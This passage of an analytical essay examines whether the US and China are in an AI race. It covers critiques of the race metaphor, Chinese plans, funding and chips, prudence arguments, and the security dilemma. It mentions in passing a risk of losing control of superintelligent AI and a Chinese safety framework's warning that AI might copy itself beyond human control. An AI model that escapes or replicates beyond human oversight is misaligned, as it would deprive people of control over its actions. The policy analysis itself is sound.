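- Talk of a race can by itself crowd out public debate and consultation, and it can start a real race.
- In a real race, developers may cut corners on safety, and conflict becomes more likely.
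- If somebody wins, power is concentrated in the winner's hands, with a risk of abuse and further conflict.

Talk of a race can harm public debate even if no race exists. A minister can skip a consultation by telling parliament that there is no time for one because China is ahead, even if China is making no progress.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed other ways to describe the same work: AI for the good of the world, cooperation on safety-critical systems, and responsible development as a way to earn public trust. They argued that it would matter less who developed AI first if its power and benefits were widely shared. They asked researchers to promote these descriptions and lobby politicians for them. But this advice is about what is useful to say, so an official who sincerely believed that China was racing could hear it as a request to keep quiet.

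### Weapons, shared gains and civilisations

Other critics attacked the comparison itself. Heather Roff objected in 2019 that AI is not a weapon in its own right, and that private companies do most of the development, which makes the military part hard to separate from the rest. Before 1914 the British and German navies could count each other's battleships, but nobody can count AI that way. But when rivals can't measure each other's strength, both may go to war expecting to win, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Not every analyst agreed with Roff. CSET's *Mainframes* also cites Crispin Rovere's 2020 article *Explained: The Artificial Intelligence Race is an Arms Race*.

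In their 2018 essay, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding objected that zero-sum thinking, the idea that one country's gain must be another's loss, fits missiles much better than it fits most uses of AI. If a hospital in Beijing publishes a better method for reading scans, patients in Ohio can benefit too. They also noted that Google returned fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018. Google's counts are rough, but the web itself was not growing nearly that fast.

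Kerry McInerney's objection concerns racial prejudice. McInerney followed American coverage in 2022 and 2023 through daily news alerts and found that writers often presented the contest as a clash between two civilisations, with China as devious and brutal. American writers had used similar language about Japan in the 1980s, when Japanese carmakers were taking sales from American ones. In 1982, amid resentment of this competition, two white men in the Detroit area beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death. McInerney sees the same suspicion of Asian Americans in the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions from 2018 to 2022.

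McInerney chose the articles by reading headlines, so the study can't show how common such hostile language is. A writer can also be prejudiced against China and still be right about its laboratories. But prejudice can lead people to accept weak evidence, and if two civilisations were irreconcilable, there would be little point in negotiating. The language has continued. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China".

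### The claim that the race began as a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh later made the much stronger claim that the story of an American–Chinese race for dominance had begun as a fiction and in important ways still was one. He wrote this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a book chapter that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes. A race needs two sides that both want to win, and he could find only one side that did. He thought people associated with the United States had created and promoted the story almost by themselves, and that the real race to AGI was mainly between American companies.

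This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper, in which he and Cave treated China's goals as a real change. The two positions are compatible only if "dominance" means much more than leadership. A country can want the world's leading AI industry, as China did, without seeking a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

The belief that AI could give such an advantage assumes that AI systems will become good enough to do AI research, and that each improvement will then speed up the next, so that even a small lead keeps growing. It also assumes that the leader would use its systems to design new weapons and defences until it could disarm its opponents without suffering much harm itself.

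This theory also answers a common objection to the race metaphor. A Lawfare article argued that a race implies a finish line and that AI competition has none, because rivals quickly copy the leader's discoveries. If AI could improve itself fast enough, the finish line would be the point after which nobody could catch up. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that such a point is plausible. Rendall and colleagues think the first step may already have begun, because AI engineering now relies so much on AI coding agents. So the critics and their opponents can agree that AI may become enormously powerful and still disagree about whether China's government is trying to build such AI first.

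### China's plans, money and chips

The AI+ initiative is China's most comprehensive AI strategy since the 2017 plan. According to Transformer, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The targets the State Council set in August 2025 are for the adoption of smart devices and AI agents, which should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China's economic planners see AI as a general-purpose technology and have compared it with the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

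China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes a line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes "explore" as a sign of caution, and the word is weaker than a target with a date. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The same ambiguity had already alarmed some American readers of the 2017 plan.

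Public documents can't rule out a secret programme. The United States, for example, didn't publish a plan for the Manhattan Project. But computing power is harder to hide than a plan. A national effort to build AGI by the American method of training ever larger models would require the government to bring scarce chips together, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. Chinese laboratories also have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it therefore wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on computing power and AGI.

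*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Chinese government announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics as a sign of state interest. But officials expected the fund behind that figure to raise the money over 20 years, much of it from local governments and private investors, and to spend it on other technologies as well. That averages about $7 billion a year, while American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres.

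Transformer, however, overstates the gap between laboratories by comparing the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Zhipu is a start-up, so Alibaba would be a fairer comparison. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years.

Alibaba's chief executive has also called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have said they want to build it. American companies therefore aren't alone in the race to AGI, though they have far more money and chips. Chinese researchers also disagree more than American ones about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks it needs a body that can act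 in the physical world. The government supports his institute, so Chinese officials evidently have some interest in AGI, but supporting an institute whose leader doubts the American approach is very different from racing the Americans to build AGI.

This evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on the narrow question of a government race to AGI. It is less independent than it looks, because Transformer's article draws on the paper Liu wrote with him, and Rendall and colleagues, who reach a similar conclusion, cite the same paper. But others, whatever they think of the race story, can check whether the Chinese government has pooled scarce chips for AGI.

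### The evidence that China is competing

China's leaders also saw AI as a field of international competition. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI was a strategic lever for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. The 2017 plan had called for the armed forces to use AI in command and decision-making, and the government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that both Beijing and Washington believe technology competition is becoming a zero-sum game, but adds that nobody has a clear idea of what winning would look like. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that Americans built the story of a race almost alone is therefore too strong if it covers technological rivalry in general.

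China has also spent heavily on chips. A state investment fund for the industry has raised money in three rounds since 2014. The third, in May 2024, came to 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, slightly more than the first two combined. Self-sufficiency in chips would help China's civilian economy whatever happened with AGI, but it would also remove the main obstacle to a Chinese AGI programme.

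Chinese laboratories now produce some of the strongest models that anyone can download, which makes it harder to argue that China is too far behind to matter. Critics of the race story could once make that argument easily. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, lists the exaggeration of China's AI capabilities among their complaints. But releasing these models makes China an odd competitor, since a state close to a decisive advantage would hardly let its rivals download the models behind it.

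Some people who favour competing don't think Beijing is racing to AGI yet. In his 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI later and then become "a formidable adversary". China already has engineers, electricity and good laboratories, and its government could take control of those laboratories quickly. If AGI is only a few years away, waiting for proof of Chinese intentions would mean acting too late. This argument is a good answer to anyone who relies on the wording of the AI+ initiative, because a 2025 policy is weak evidence of what officials would do after a breakthrough in 2027.

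Dario Amodei reasons similarly about chips. He wants democracies to have better models than China because even a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He has described a strategy in which allied democracies develop AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that join them. This strategy depends on export controls working. Babic and Wong (2026), who criticise zero-sum thinking about AI, quote the chip historian Chris Miller as saying that the controls have "significantly" slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking.

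In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But some people who take the threat seriously don't want a race. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both done much to spread the race story, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They compared a nation that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they also warned of "global Russian roulette", in which officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

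### Whether it is prudent to assume a race

According to the argument from prudence, even a small chance that China is racing, or soon will be, seems enough to justify racing. Preparing for a race that never comes wastes money, but a country that fails to prepare for a real one may lose everything.

An example with invented numbers shows where this argument can fail. Suppose China has a 10 percent chance of racing and, if it races unopposed, a 50 percent chance of gaining dominance. Suppose also that the United States could cut that 50 percent chance to 10 percent by racing.

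| American choice | Chance that China races | Chance it then dominates | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Race, and China's choice doesn't change | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Race, and China responds by racing | 60% | 10% | 6% |

Racing is prudent if American behaviour has no effect on China. If racing makes a Chinese effort much more likely, it leaves the United States worse off on the measure it cares about. With these numbers, racing becomes the worse choice once it raises the chance that China races above 50 percent. But if China has a 40 percent chance of racing even when the United States holds back, racing is safer, because holding back carries a 20 percent risk and racing carries at most 10 percent, even if China is certain to respond. The argument from prudence therefore still depends on evidence about China.

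The table also omits every risk except Chinese dominance. Rendall and colleagues add the risks of war and of people losing control of AI altogether. A state could attack first because it fears, even wrongly, that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Taiwan increases the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system pursue the right goals, building one first may be a disaster for the winner too.

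Aschenbrenner responds to the safety problem by arguing that a country with a year's lead can use part of that year to make its systems safe, and then negotiate from strength. This is an advantage over a close race, where any pause lets a rival pass. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China will neither attack beforehand nor refuse the terms, and that the American government would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. They and others they cite also raise the possibility that espionage would soon wipe out the lead.

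### How a false belief could make itself true

International-relations scholars use the term security dilemma for a situation in which one state's attempts to protect itself alarm another, whose response then seems to confirm the first state's fears. Applied to AI, it would work like this:

1. American officials conclude, on weak evidence, that China is racing to AGI.
2. They restrict chip sales, resist safety rules that might slow their companies, and announce that they intend to win.
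3. Chinese officials can't be sure what the Americans would do with a decisive lead, so they plan for the worst.
4. They put more money into chips, retaliate against American industry, and limit contact between researchers.
5. American officials take these moves as proof that they were right, and tighten their own policies.

Talk of a race can help create one even if nobody lies or acts foolishly. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues that "us-versus-them" language wins government support at home but gives China a reason to join the race. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, raises a similar concern. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the collection argues that the idea of a race is powerful less because it is accurate than because it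 can fulfil itself. Paul Triolo, who helped translate China's plan in 2017, warns in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that winner-takes-all thinking in Washington raises the risk of conflict with China.

The nuclear arms race is a precedent for the early steps. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that much of America's nuclear build-up came from false beliefs that first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union was ahead. When American politicians were warning of a "missile gap" around 1960, the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. It later built well over a thousand. Soviet leaders had reasons to build them besides the American build-up, but by then the two countries were in a race, whether or not they had been in one before.

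The clearest evidence of step four in AI is China's retaliation over chips. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its export controls, and the next day China banned exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics, to the United States. China suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce. Trust between researchers has also suffered. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that Chinese officials told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States, where the authorities might detain them or press them for secrets.

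A Chinese official who wanted a larger budget could now quote American rhetoric, just as American officials used Putin's remark. Babic and Wong report that Trump said in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and would win it. Rendall and colleagues quote his later statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to what Putin told Russian schoolchildren in 2017.

There is less evidence that such statements have hurt Chinese advocates of safety rules. Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made such advocates' work very hard. A rule that slows Chinese companies is harder to defend when the Americans have announced that they intend to win. But this is one person's comment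 at one meeting. That September, Chinese authorities published an updated safety framework, which warns that AI could make it easier to develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and might copy itself beyond human control. Chinese national laboratories also test advanced models for dangers. The advocates haven't been silenced, though they may have achieved less than they would have otherwise.

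The American and Chinese governments have not fully acted as if they were in a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way when they wrote *Against racing to AGI* (2025), although some people already believed it was. A year later, in a paper with Rendall, they still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which does not fit well with racing against China. According to a 2026 Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer, the two governments were considering official talks on AI.

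Some facts count against the idea that American policy caused China's behaviour. China set up its chip fund in 2014, three years before its AI plan and eight years before the main American export controls, so the controls can explain at most why China later spent more. Relaxing the controls hasn't reliably reassured Chinese officials. When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of a weakened chip in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected security flaws and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Perhaps China wanted its own chips regardless of what the Americans did. Or perhaps several years of controls had convinced Chinese officials that America could cut off any supply, and lifting one restriction came too late to change their minds.

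Without this kind of testing, nothing could refute the theory. If China announced a national AGI project tomorrow, people who had warned of a race would say they had been right all along, and their critics would say the warnings had caused it. The project's timing and China's reasons for it would help to decide between them. If the project followed new American restrictions, and Chinese officials cited those restrictions to defend it, that would support the critics. If it followed a technical breakthrough at a Chinese laboratory while Washington was relaxing its controls, that would be much better evidence that China had its own reasons to race.
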